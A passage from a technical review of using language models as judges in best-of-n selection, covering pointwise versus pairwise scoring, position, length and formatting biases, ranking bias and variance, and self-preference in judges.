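The large gain for Qwen3-8B is uncertain. A forced mate counts as 100 pawns, so one position can move the average by a third of a pawn. The paper gives no interval for this model, though the intervals for the other two models exclude zero. Some of Qwen3-8B's gain could also come from filtering out illegal moves, which score zero.

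### Chat answers: large gains, then a reversal

The evidence for ordinary chat prompts is mixed. Landesberg tested an outside judge, GPT-5, on four answers per prompt: two from the same Llama-3.3-70B set-up, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama-405B. When GPT-5 scored these answers one at a time, it recovered only 21.0% of the possible gain over a random pick.

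Landesberg then tried comparison in three ways. The table shows the recovery in each test.

| Test | Judge | Size | Pointwise | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two answers | GPT-5 | 7,000 pairs | 21.1% | 61.2% |
| Choose among four, some pairs compared | GPT-5 | 3,741 prompts | 20.7% | 51.3% |
| Choose among four, all six pairs compared | GPT-5 | 40 prompts | 79.8% | 68.6% |
| Choose among four, all six pairs compared | GPT-4.1-mini | 100 prompts | 26.2% | 12.3% |

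Most of the gain in the first row comes from pairs that separate scoring left tied. GPT-5's separate scores differed in only about 40% of the pairs, and in those they favoured the better answer 75.2% of the time. Its direct choices were right 81.1% of the time. Raising accuracy from 75.2% to 81.1% only on the pairs that scoring could already separate would have increased overall accuracy by about 2 points. The actual increase, with ties counted as half, was 20 points, from 60.5% to 80.6%. The pairs included 500 in which one answer was deliberately bad, which made the recovery figures higher than they would be for similar answers alone.

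The second row is closer to best-of-n selection, but comparisons of all six pairs were available for only 0.02% of prompts. Ties still fell from 65.1% to 41.2% of pairs, and GPT-5 chose the best answer 40.8% of the time, up from 31.8%.

When Landesberg ran all six comparisons for every prompt, the result reversed. Pointwise scoring recovered more for both judges and used less than half as many tokens. Landesberg doesn't test why this happened, but the paper's other results narrow the possible causes.

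GPT-5's pointwise scores recovered 79.8% of the possible gain in this test, compared with 21.0% on the full set of 5,000 prompts. If scoring gets most of the gain, ties can't be causing much of a loss, and comparing answers can add little. The same pattern appears elsewhere in the paper. The newer GPT-5.2 gave equal scores in only 24.8% of pairs and recovered 69.4%. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, where only 19.4% of pairs tied, pointwise scoring recovered 86.7%.

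It isn't clear why GPT-5's scores worked so much better on these 40 prompts. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole 59-point jump. The margin of error was about 2 points on the full set and would be about 25 points on 40 prompts. The mix of answers can have a large effect: adding the deliberately bad answers to the full set raised GPT-5's recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%.

GPT-4.1-mini's scores were equal in 57.8% of pairs in a separate test on 500 prompts, so a lack of ties can't explain its result. Its comparisons may have been inaccurate. The judge also saw each pair in only one order, so any preference for the first or second position went uncorrected.

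Both reversals could also be partly noise. By the same estimate, the margin of error on 100 prompts is about 16 points, although a comparison on the same prompts should be somewhat more precise. Using four of the six comparisons did better than using all six, at 73.2% for GPT-5 and 14.5% for GPT-4.1-mini, which also suggests noise, because extra comparisons should help if they carry any information. Two thirds of the full token count is still 37% more than pointwise scoring used for GPT-5 and 60% more for GPT-4.1-mini, though Landesberg describes the four-comparison version as matching the pointwise token budget.

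These small tests are too weak to show that scoring is generally better for chat answers, but they do show that the gain on isolated pairs may not carry over to larger pools. None of the paper's comparisons used four fresh samples from one model, the usual situation in best-of-n selection. Landesberg did test pointwise scoring on such pools, with 24 prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini recovered only 2.2%.

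### Difficulty and budget

Singh and colleagues report that comparison helps most on hard problems. With GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench v6, pairwise judging raised accuracy from 40.2% to 63.9% on hard problems and by 15.4 points on medium ones. On easy problems, the model was already right 99.3% of the time. These gains are measured against a single sampled answer, so pointwise scoring might have produced some of them too.

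Lin and colleagues reported the opposite pattern. With Qwen3-14B on the same benchmark, CAPS's lead over pointwise scoring shrank as problems got harder, from 8.7 points on easy problems to 6.0 on medium ones and 2.5 on hard ones.

The mix of samples in each pool may explain both results, since a judge can only help when a problem has both correct and incorrect samples. GPT-OSS-20B had almost no incorrect samples on easy problems and plenty of both kinds on hard ones. Qwen3-14B was right 70.5% of the time on easy problems, which left room for improvement, but only 20.3% on hard ones, where many pools may have held no correct sample. A problem's difficulty for the model being used is therefore a better guide to whether a judge can help than its official difficulty label.

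The token budget matters at least as much. Lin and colleagues measured about 4,000 tokens per solution and 500 tokens of instructions per call. At those lengths, scoring 16 solutions once takes about 72,000 input tokens, while CAPS takes about 93,000 and V1-Infer about 408,000. So reading far more text can't explain CAPS's lead over pointwise scoring on code. It might explain V1-Infer's lead, since 408,000 tokens would be enough to score all 16 solutions more than five times.

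Five rounds of scoring don't necessarily close the gap, however. Landesberg had GPT-5 score four chat answers to each of 500 prompts, five times per answer. Averaging the scores cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Scoring every answer once and rescoring the top two only when their scores were close achieved most of that gain, reaching 51.0% with an average of 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20.

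## Position, length and style biases

When a judge compares two samples in one prompt, its verdict can depend on which comes first, or on their lengths and styles, even when these have nothing to do with quality. Differences in length and style are easier to spot side by side than an error in the reasoning.

### Position bias in pairs

The usual test for position bias gives a judge the same pair twice, in opposite orders. If the judge picks the same slot both times, the order decided the verdict. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, ran this test on summaries of 200 science news articles. Four models wrote the summaries, all of similar length relative to the article, and four judges had to pick a winner from each pair. The order decided between 24% and 53% of the pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt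 layout.

The layout could reverse the bias. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first slot in both orders for 52% of pairs and the second slot for 1%. When the article came last, it picked the second slot for 26% and the first for 7%. The judge favoured the slot next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout.

Position bias also varies between judges. In a test on summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the second slot in both orders 794 times and the first slot in both orders once. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the counts were 68 and 38.

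*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* measured position bias among samples from a single model, which is closer to best-of-n selection, although a different model judged them. Across five benchmarks, GPT-5-mini picked the first of two GPT-5.2 samples 32% to 36% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash was less biased on Gemini 3.1 Pro's samples, picking the first 43% to 49% of the time. On HMMT problems, GPT-5-mini picked the first sample 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written both, but 68% of the time when Qwen3-8B had. A correction based on one model's samples could therefore increase the bias on another's.

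Some recent tests show almost no position bias. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of identical responses and let them declare a tie. For each judge, the rates of picking the two slots differed by at most 4 percentage points. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to multiple-choice questions in each position from A to D. Qwen3-235B's accuracy varied by 12.1 points across positions when it answered directly, but by only 2.7 when it reasoned step by step. Models with a thinking mode were barely affected.

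Neither task is much like choosing between two plausible samples. A judge can easily see that identical texts are tied, and it can often work out the answer to a multiple-choice question itself. Zarei and colleagues suggest that judges fall back on position when they can't otherwise separate the candidates. But it is hard to predict which pairs are at risk, because the pairs whose verdicts depended on order in their test were barely more similar in wording or structure than the others.

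### Position bias in long lists

Position bias can be small in short lists. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) collected 15,000 rankings of five responses, each written by a different model. Without position bias, each slot would hold the winner 20% of the time, and the actual figures ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%.

In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models between 5 and 160 options, one of them correct. As the list grew, the models became less accurate and chose options near the front more often. A correct option near the end was less likely to displace a wrong one the model already favoured.

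Long prompts explain only part of this. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text didn't lower Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions, but lowered it by up to 8.5 points on medical ones. With 160 options, splitting them into small groups or combining the choices from several shuffled orders raised accuracy by about 20 points. The options were prepared answers rather than a model's own samples, which are often much longer.

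A newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, had the same problem in *LLMs as Acquisition Policies for Finite-Pool Materials Optimization* (2026), where models chose promising materials from a list. When it saw the whole list of steels at once, it chose almost nothing after the first 100 entries. The bias was much weaker in small batches, which is one reason to split a large pool across several prompts.

### Separating merit from the slot

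Suppose one sample beats another 70% of the time when it is shown first and 50% when it is shown second. The average, 60%, estimates its win rate without position bias, and its position shifts that rate by 10 points in either direction.

The Bradley–Terry model gives nearly the same answer. Let d be the difference in strength between the two samples and β the advantage of coming first. Then

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{first}}}{1-p_{\text{first}}} = d + \beta, \qquad \log\frac{p_{\text{second}}}{1-p_{\text{second}}} = d - \beta$$

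The left-hand sides are 0.85 and 0, so d and β are both 0.42. Coming first therefore helps the sample as much as its advantage over its rival does. With β removed, the sample wins 60.4% of the time. The two methods can differ more when the win rates are close to 0% or 100%, but they always agree on which sample the judge prefers.

The table shows how often each rule would choose the sample, assuming that verdicts are independent of each other.

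| Rule | Calls | Sample wins | Rival wins | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample always first | 1 | 70% | 30% | – |
| Order chosen at random | 1 | 60% | 40% | – |
| Both orders, coin toss if they disagree | 2 | 60% | 40% | – |
| Both orders, no verdict if they disagree | 2 | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| Five calls in each order, majority wins | 10 | 74% | 26% | – |

All of these rules recover the judge's preference, which may be wrong. If a judge prefers an incorrect sample in both orders, swapping the order won't reveal the mistake.

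### What the remedies cost

Shuffling the candidates takes no extra calls and turns the systematic advantage of certain positions into noise. Averaging over more shuffles reduces the noise, but each shuffle takes another call. Sixteen samples have about 21 trillion possible orders, so a listwise method can try only a few. Repeating the judgment without shuffling doesn't reduce position bias. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) describes a system for visual puzzles that runs its judge three times with the candidates in the same order, and lists this as a limitation.

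Keeping only the verdicts that stay the same when the two samples swap positions takes two calls per pair. In the example, the sample wins 70% of those verdicts, but in half the comparisons the two calls disagree and there is no winner. The aspect-wise tournaments break these disagreements at random. As the table shows, this gives the same odds as a single call in random order, so the second call is wasted. When a program adds up results over several matches, counting a disagreement as half a win for each sample keeps the extra information.

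Soumik counted disagreements as ties, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 4.7 points on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions. Some of the gain may come from declaring more ties, since the human labels also include them, and extra ties are little help in picking a winner.

Zarei and colleagues found a similar problem when they let judges answer "Equal" and had them analyse both summaries before answering. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. But in more than half of cases the judges answered "Equal" both times, and they picked the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29%. When judges compared overall quality, adding the "Equal" option without the analysis increased disagreement in six of eight settings.

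Another remedy is to put each sample first in half of its matches. Position bias then roughly cancels in the sample's total, with no extra calls. A ring of comparisons, like the one that opens the pivot tournament, does this if each sample comes first against one neighbour and second against the other. The individual verdicts are still biased, so this doesn't help in a knockout, where a single loss eliminates a sample. The cancellation is also incomplete if position matters more in some matches than in others.

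Calibration corrects the probabilities behind a verdict instead. Li, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *CalibraEval*, start with a set of pairs that need no correct labels. The judge sees each pair three times: in its original form, with the positions swapped, and with the letters A and B swapped. If $s_0$, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the probabilities it gives to the letter A, an unbiased judge would have $s_0 = s_1$ and $s_0 + s_2 = 1$. The method finds an increasing function g that brings the judge closer to this by minimising, over all the pairs,

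$$\sum_i \left[g(s_0^i)+g(s_2^i)-1\right]^2 + \left[g(s_0^i)-g(s_1^i)\right]^2 - \lambda\left[g(s_0^i)-g(s_2^i)\right]^2$$

The last term, with λ set to 0.5, keeps g from returning 0.5 for every pair. After this preparation, each new comparison takes only one call.

CalibraEval helped weaker judges most. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 65.8% to 68.1%, while GPT-4o's average consistency when the answers were swapped rose only from 78.1 to 78.5 out of 100. Like expected ratings, the method depends on token probabilities and has the same practical problems. Since g is the same for every pair, it can correct a judge's average preference for a slot but not a preference that changes from pair to pair.

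Telling the judge to ignore the order of the answers takes less compute but is unreliable. In the same experiments, doing so lowered average consistency for five of the six models.

Scoring each answer alone avoids bias from the order in which answers are presented, but *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the options in a scoring rubric also biases the result. Its remedy, as with comparisons, is to average over different orders.

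### Length as a bias and as a clue

Judges often prefer the longer of two texts, but the longer one may also be better. Among the first drafts that Zarei and colleagues collected, the longer summary won 74% of the time. After they had the models rewrite their summaries to a fixed length budget, the winners were only about one word longer than the losers on average, and the longer summary won 57% of the time.

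Soumik tested length more directly by padding answers to about 2.8 times their original length, so a fair judge should declare a tie. Llama-3.3-70B chose the padded version over the original by 44 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so by 40. GPT-4o was almost neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the original by 12 points. When the shorter answer had been cut off partway, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

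Reasoning seems to help here too. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), turning on a judge's thinking mode raised its consistency from 73.9 to 83.5 in tests of length bias.

When a model answers the same question several times, an answer's length can be a clue to whether it is correct. *ShorterBetter* (2025) took ten answers to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small reasoning models. On problems with both correct and incorrect answers, the incorrect ones were on average 5,541 tokens longer for one model and 5,910 longer for the other. *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) also found that reasoning models' shorter answers to a question were more often correct, but it found almost no such link for models that don't reason at length.

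*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) ranked the answers to each question by length and found that accuracy first rose with length and then fell, so the shortest answer isn't always the safest choice. In the invented pool of eight samples, both the shortest (sample 2) and the longest (sample 7) are wrong.

Comparing lengths across questions is less useful for selection, because hard questions tend to produce both longer answers and more errors. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that length is related to difficulty even among problems that a model solves. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that incorrect answers are longer for nearly all the models it tested, but some of that gap may come from the difficulty of the questions. Length is also a weak guide to whether any one answer is correct. *U-Space* (2026) found that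 the lengths of correct and incorrect answers overlap heavily.

A judge that favours long samples may do particular harm with reasoning models, because their longer samples are more often wrong. But making the judge ignore length altogether could remove useful evidence about which samples are correct. These studies mostly measured the length of the model's reasoning, which may not be available to a judge that is given only the finished solution.

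A mild preference for short solutions seems to reduce accuracy very little. The aspect-wise experiments added a judge for conciseness and gave its vote three times the weight of any other judge's. The chosen solutions to AIME and HMMT problems became 8% to 16% shorter, and no test lost more than three correct answers.

### Formatting, tone and other distractions

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. When shown the same content in plain prose and in markdown, four of the five judges preferred markdown by 40 to 76 percentage points, and the fifth, GPT-4o, preferred it by 10. On 30 of these pairs, two human readers chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Samples that one model writes from the same prompt probably differ less in format, and a program can strip the formatting before judging.

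Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether such distractions mislead a judge more when it compares responses than when it scores them alone. They recorded which of two MT-Bench responses each judge preferred, then told OpenAI's o3-mini to make the losing response more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing the facts. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten response.

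Rewriting answers flipped about 35% of pairwise preferences and about 9% of preferences based on separate scores. The results were similar for all four judges (Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters) and all three kinds of rewriting. The pairwise test showed each pair in both orders, so position bias is unlikely to explain the difference. The same weakness could distort a leaderboard. When Tripathi and colleagues made the answers of three low-ranked models more assertive, those models climbed much further under pairwise judging than under separate scoring.

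A second test used responses of equal quality. GPT-4 wrote answers that met three formatting rules a program could check, then produced versions with a distracting tone that still met them. The judges had to assess only whether each response followed the rules. In pairwise comparisons, they declared a tie 2.4% to 7.3% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. When they scored each response separately, the scores tied in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases.

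Those figures don't prove that separate scoring is more accurate, because a judge that gave every response a 4 would always tie and never flip. Tripathi and colleagues weighted their scores by token probabilities, which should rarely produce exact ties, so they presumably rounded the scores before counting ties. Rounding would also hide small changes in a score. If two samples are equally good, letting tone decide between them does no harm.

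A third test gives better evidence that separate scoring is robust, because it shows that the scores also respond to real faults. Tripathi and colleagues paired a response that followed all three rules with one that broke one, two or three of them. Pairwise comparison and separate scoring both usually picked the better response, especially when the other broke more rules. When the worse response also sounded assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, particularly if that response broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of separate scoring hardly changed.

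A judge can easily spot a broken formatting rule without seeing a second response. But in Landesberg's test on chat answers, separate scores often missed differences that direct comparison found. Much of the low flip rate on open-ended MT-Bench questions could therefore come from scores that missed real differences between answers. Those questions also had no correct answers, so the test counted changed verdicts rather than errors.

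None of these judges evaluated its own samples. The tone changes made by GPT-4 and o3-mini were also deliberate, and probably larger than the differences among samples from one model. So the 35% figure is a poor estimate of how often tone would change the result of best-of-n selection.

### Misleading pairs and ordinary pairs

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that whether comparing responses or scoring each one alone works better depends on the kind of pair. They used 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, in which one response follows the instruction and the other looks good but doesn't. They also used ordinary chat responses from MT-Bench and RewardBench. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the human label. Models other than the judges wrote most of the responses.

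| Judge | Misleading pairs: alone | Misleading pairs: compared | MT-Bench: alone | MT-Bench: compared | RewardBench chat: alone | RewardBench chat: compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 51.6% | 60.7% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 54.6% | 67.9% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 52.3% | 69.4% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

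Separate scoring did better on every misleading set, while comparison did better on every ordinary one. Ties don't fully explain comparison's lead on the ordinary sets, because the RewardBench test used expected ratings, which rarely tie. On the misleading pairs, separate scoring led by 16.3 points with GPT-3.5 but by only 1.9 points with GPT-4o, a difference of six pairs. Stronger judges may be harder to mislead, though all four of these models are now old.

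Jeong and colleagues read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge correctly described the weakness of the response it then chose.

In one comparison, the instruction asked for an example of artificial intelligence. One response listed many applications and the other described a single robot vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5 chose the list because it was more comprehensive. When the model analysed each response separately before comparing them, its analysis showed that the list didn't follow the instruction, and it chose the vacuum cleaner.

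That two-step method is called PREPAIR. The judge writes an analysis of each response alone, then sees both responses and both analyses and picks a winner. On the misleading pairs, it raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 36.1% to 54.2% and GPT-4o-mini's from 68.0% to 78.1%, but GPT-4o gained only 0.3 points. On MT-Bench, it made little difference for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and lowered accuracy by about three points for both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4. A program can reuse each analysis in every match, so a knockout among sixteen samples would take 31 calls instead of 15.

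Most wrong samples in best-of-n selection aren't written to mislead, which may be why comparison did so well in the direct tests on mathematics and code. But best-of-n selects whichever sample the judge ranks highest, and a larger pool is more likely to include a wrong answer that looks better than the right one.

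## Errors that repeated judging does not remove, and self-preference

A judge can score a wrong sample above a correct one by chance in a single judgment, or because it prefers the wrong sample almost every time. Averaging more judgments corrects the first kind of error but not the second. Buvanesh and colleagues split a judge's ranking error into two parts to find out how much of it repeated judging can still remove. Self-preference may cause some of the remaining errors, since in self-evaluation the judge also wrote the samples.

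### Bias and variance in a ranking

Take one correct and one incorrect sample for the same question. Let Z be 1 if the incorrect sample scores at least as high as the correct one, and 0 if it doesn't. If the judge misranks the pair with probability p, the average of Z is p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 changes nothing, so the average of Z² is also p. A variance is the average of the square minus the square of the average, which here is p − p², or p(1 − p). Rearranging gives

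$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

A perfect judge would have p = 0, so the judge's bias is p and its squared bias is p². The variance measures how much the judge's ranking of the pair changes from run to run, whether or not its usual ranking is right.

If a judge misranks a pair 30% of the time, the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.21. If it misranks the pair 80% of the time, the squared bias is 0.64 and the variance is 0.16. The variance is lower at 80% because the judge's verdicts are more consistent, even though most of them are wrong.

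Averaging several ratings per sample moves each score towards its long-run mean. To see the effect, suppose that the incorrect sample's lead in one run follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and that the runs are independent. After M runs, the chance of a wrong order is

$$p_M = \Phi\left(\sqrt{M}\,\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. For the 30% pair, μ/σ is −0.52, because the correct sample has the higher mean. More runs make that figure more negative and the error approaches 0. For the 80% pair, μ/σ is 0.84, and the error approaches 1.

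The last three columns of the table describe a question with nine pairs that start at 30% and one that starts at 80%.

| Runs averaged | Error on a 30% pair | Error on the 80% pair | All ten pairs: squared bias | All ten pairs: variance | All ten pairs: ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.145 | 0.205 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 |

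Squared bias falls at first because even a pair that the judge usually gets right contributes 0.09 to it. It then levels off at 0.10, the share of pairs in which the incorrect sample has the higher mean. More runs beyond that point can only make the judge's errors on those pairs more consistent.

For a whole pool, the method averages both parts over every pair of one correct and one incorrect sample. If $C^+$ is the set of correct samples and $C^-$ the set of incorrect ones, the expected ranking error is

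$$\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{R}] = \frac{1}{|C^+|\,|C^-|} \sum_{i \in C^-} \sum_{j \in C^+} \left[p_{ij}^2 + p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})\right]$$

The invented pool has three correct and five incorrect samples, which make fifteen pairs of one correct and one incorrect sample. The pointwise ratings misrank four of these pairs, counting ties, so the ranking error is 27%. Dividing by the number of pairs keeps the error between 0 and 1 regardless of how many correct and incorrect samples there are.

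Buvanesh and colleagues repeated each complete ranking 20 times to estimate $p_{ij}$. Squaring an estimate from so few runs slightly overstates the squared bias, so they subtracted a small correction from the squared bias and added it to the variance. For a pair misranked in 6 of 20 runs, this changes the estimated squared bias from 0.09 to 0.079 and the estimated variance from 0.21 to 0.221.

### Where more rounds stop helping

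In the tests of SCORPIO on mathematics, code and logic puzzles, Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B judged pools of 128 of their own samples in random groups of four. Between rounds 10 and 20, variance fell by 19% to 28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error.

The variance closely followed $a + b/\sqrt{M}$, so it fell more slowly than the variance of an average score, which falls as $1/M$. A likely reason is that the order stays uncertain only for pairs whose mean ratings differ by less than the remaining noise, which shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$.

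Buvanesh and colleagues extend the curve to an unlimited number of rounds and project that bias would then make up 91% to 99% of the remaining error. This assumes that bias stays at the level measured after twenty rounds. Part of it could still fall slowly, but a large drop is unlikely because the measurements were flat between rounds ten and twenty.

The persistent errors keep the judge from choosing a correct answer on many problems where the pool contains one. Averaged over the two models and three tests, SCORPIO's accuracy levelled off 14.3 points below pass@128. A larger pool can widen the gap. When GPT-OSS-20B chose among its own samples with V1-Infer, going from 8 samples to 128 raised its accuracy slightly, but the gap to pass@N grew from about 5 to 11 points on LiveCodeBench and from about 6 to 11 on HMMT.

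The same pattern appeared on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Gemini-3.1-Pro stopped improving about 9 points below pass@8. Its variance was still falling as its bias leveled off, so inconsistent judging didn't cause the plateau. Some of the remaining errors, though, may come from details missing from the summaries it judged.

Changing what the judge is shown can reduce bias that repeated judging can't remove. In tests with groups of one, two, four and eight samples, the judge was more biased when it scored samples alone than when it scored them together. The HMMT logarithm problem is an extreme case, because the judge caught the mistake only when it scored samples in groups.

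Larger groups also reduce variance faster for the same money, because each call rates more samples. But on LiveCodeBench, groups of eight had higher bias than smaller groups for both models. Checking eight programs in one prompt may be harder for the judge, and cheaper rounds don't make up for errors that recur in every round. Buvanesh and colleagues settled on groups of four.

### Three things called self-preference

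Shuffling the samples helps against position bias, but it doesn't change who wrote them, so any effect of authorship stays. Researchers use "self-preference" for several such effects, and they don't all matter for best-of-n selection:

- A judge may favour its own text over another model's.
- It may accept its own wrong answers because it repeats the mistake that produced them.
- Among its own samples, it may favour the ones that are most familiar, meaning most probable under the model itself.

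A simple formula shows how each one affects a choice. Let $q_i$ be the rating that a sample would get without any self-preference. Then

$$s_i = q_i + b + c\,w_i + \lambda f_i$$

where b is a bonus for any text the judge wrote. The indicator $w_i$ is 1 if the sample contains a mistake that the judge shares and 0 otherwise, and $f_i$ is the sample's familiarity, for example its log-probability per token. The constants c and λ set the strength of the last two effects. If the same model wrote both samples, the difference between their scores is

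$$s_i - s_j = (q_i - q_j) + c\,(w_i - w_j) + \lambda\,(f_i - f_j)$$

The bonus b has dropped out, but the other two terms remain. Suppose sample 5 in the invented pool, which is right, deserves a rating of 7, and sample 4, which is wrong, deserves a 6. Their log-probabilities per token are −0.22 and −0.18, so the wrong one is more familiar.

| Effect added to the rating | Sample 5 (right) | Sample 4 (wrong) | Winner |
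|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 6 | Right |
| 1 point for any text of the judge's own | 8 | 7 | Right |
| 2 points for a mistake the judge shares | 7 | 8 | Wrong |
| 0.3 points for each 0.01 of extra log-probability | 7 | 7.2 | Wrong |

The bonus cancels out only if the scale has room for it. On a scale that stops at 10, adding two points to ratings of 9 and 8 would make them tie. The bonus also matters when a system rejects every sample below a minimum score, because more wrong answers will pass.

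### A model's own text against another's

The best-known early study of self-preference is *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles and then judged their own summaries against those of the other models and of people. Human readers preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, but GPT-4 preferred its own by a much wider margin.

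The models could also partly recognise their own writing. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% after training on 500 examples. Across the trained models, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. Panickssery and colleagues take this as evidence that recognition causes self-preference, though they acknowledge that a correlation doesn't prove it.

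They also attached author labels to the summaries. On one of their two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to favouring whichever summary carried their own name, even when the label was false. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* found a similar effect in 2026. Judges gave their own selections an average of 5.16 when the label correctly named them as the source and 4.60 when it named another model.

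Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to prevent self-preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer more favourably than outside judges did, even though it didn't know which answer was its own. Showing the names reduced the bias by about 8%.

A model's preference for its own text may also be justified. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, using tasks whose answers a program can check. Eleven open-weight models compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. They call self-preference *legitimate* when a model chooses its own answer and only that answer is correct, and *harmful* when it chooses its own answer but only the other is correct.

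On MATH500 benchmark questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 96.6% of the cases where it preferred its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Both figures can be high if the model's own answer is usually the correct one. Suppose a model is correct in 95 of 100 such pairs, and prefers its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five. About 96% of its votes for itself are then right, but it still prefers its own answer in 80% of the pairs where that answer is wrong.

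Stronger models made fewer errors but were more likely to prefer the errors they did make. This may be because the questions they get wrong are harder, so they would struggle to judge anyone's answers to them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They measured excess preference as the probability that the judge votes for its own wrong answer over a better one, minus the probability that it votes for the substitute over the same better answer. Across 37,448 comparisons, votes for the substitutes accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, leaving 10.4% that may depend on who wrote the answer.

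The self-preference that remains varies between models. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers on MATH500 an average probability of 54.1%, 20.0 points more than it gave the substitutes, although this result comes from only 20 problems. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the difference was 19.3 points. But when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiment, GPT-4 was 18 to 23 points less likely to choose its own inferior summary than another model's. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

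This control isolates the effect of authorship, but any vote for a wrong sample harms best-of-n selection. The user gets the same wrong answer whether Qwen votes for it because Qwen wrote it or because the problem is too hard for Qwen. The 89.6% figure therefore mostly corrects the explanation for these votes and doesn't make self-evaluation any safer.

The same distinction may explain a disagreement about reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that writing out reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, and that models trained for long reasoning showed even less of it. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, reasoning had an inconsistent effect, and some Qwen models became more self-preferring. Reasoning could make a judge better at rejecting everyone's errors without removing the extra credit it gives its own.

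Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, control for quality by comparing only answers whose ratings from two outside judges differ by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They also subtract a baseline taken from comparisons that don't include the judge's own text. Among 20 models, more capable ones often showed no less self-preference, and sometimes showed more. Asking the judge to compare answers on separate dimensions reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

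Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, found much stronger self-preference when judges compared their own output with another model's than when they rated each output alone. That would be a good reason to avoid comparison when the samples come from several models, but a much weaker one when a single model wrote them all, because self-preference then favors both samples in each comparison equally.

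### Accepting one's own mistakes

A model that misreads a problem while solving it may misread it again while judging. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested for this with questions about medical images. Six open-weight models answered the questions, and each then judged wrong answers from all six, one at a time and without being told which model wrote them.

Models were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was their own, even after adjusting for how readily each model accepts answers and how convincing its errors are. The odds of acceptance were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high, so a model that would otherwise accept half of such errors would accept 70% to 90% of its own.

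The odds ratios come only from wrong answers, so they could partly reflect a general preference for the model's own text, which would cancel in best-of-n selection. Another experiment gives clearer evidence of shared mistakes. The models solved the questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers, so a preference for their own text can't explain the result. They reached the same or a compatible error in 79.0% of cases.

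Repeated judging did little to help. Over five rounds, each model judged its answer and used the verdict to revise it. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end but approved by the judge, and the models corrected only 1.5% to 5.9%.

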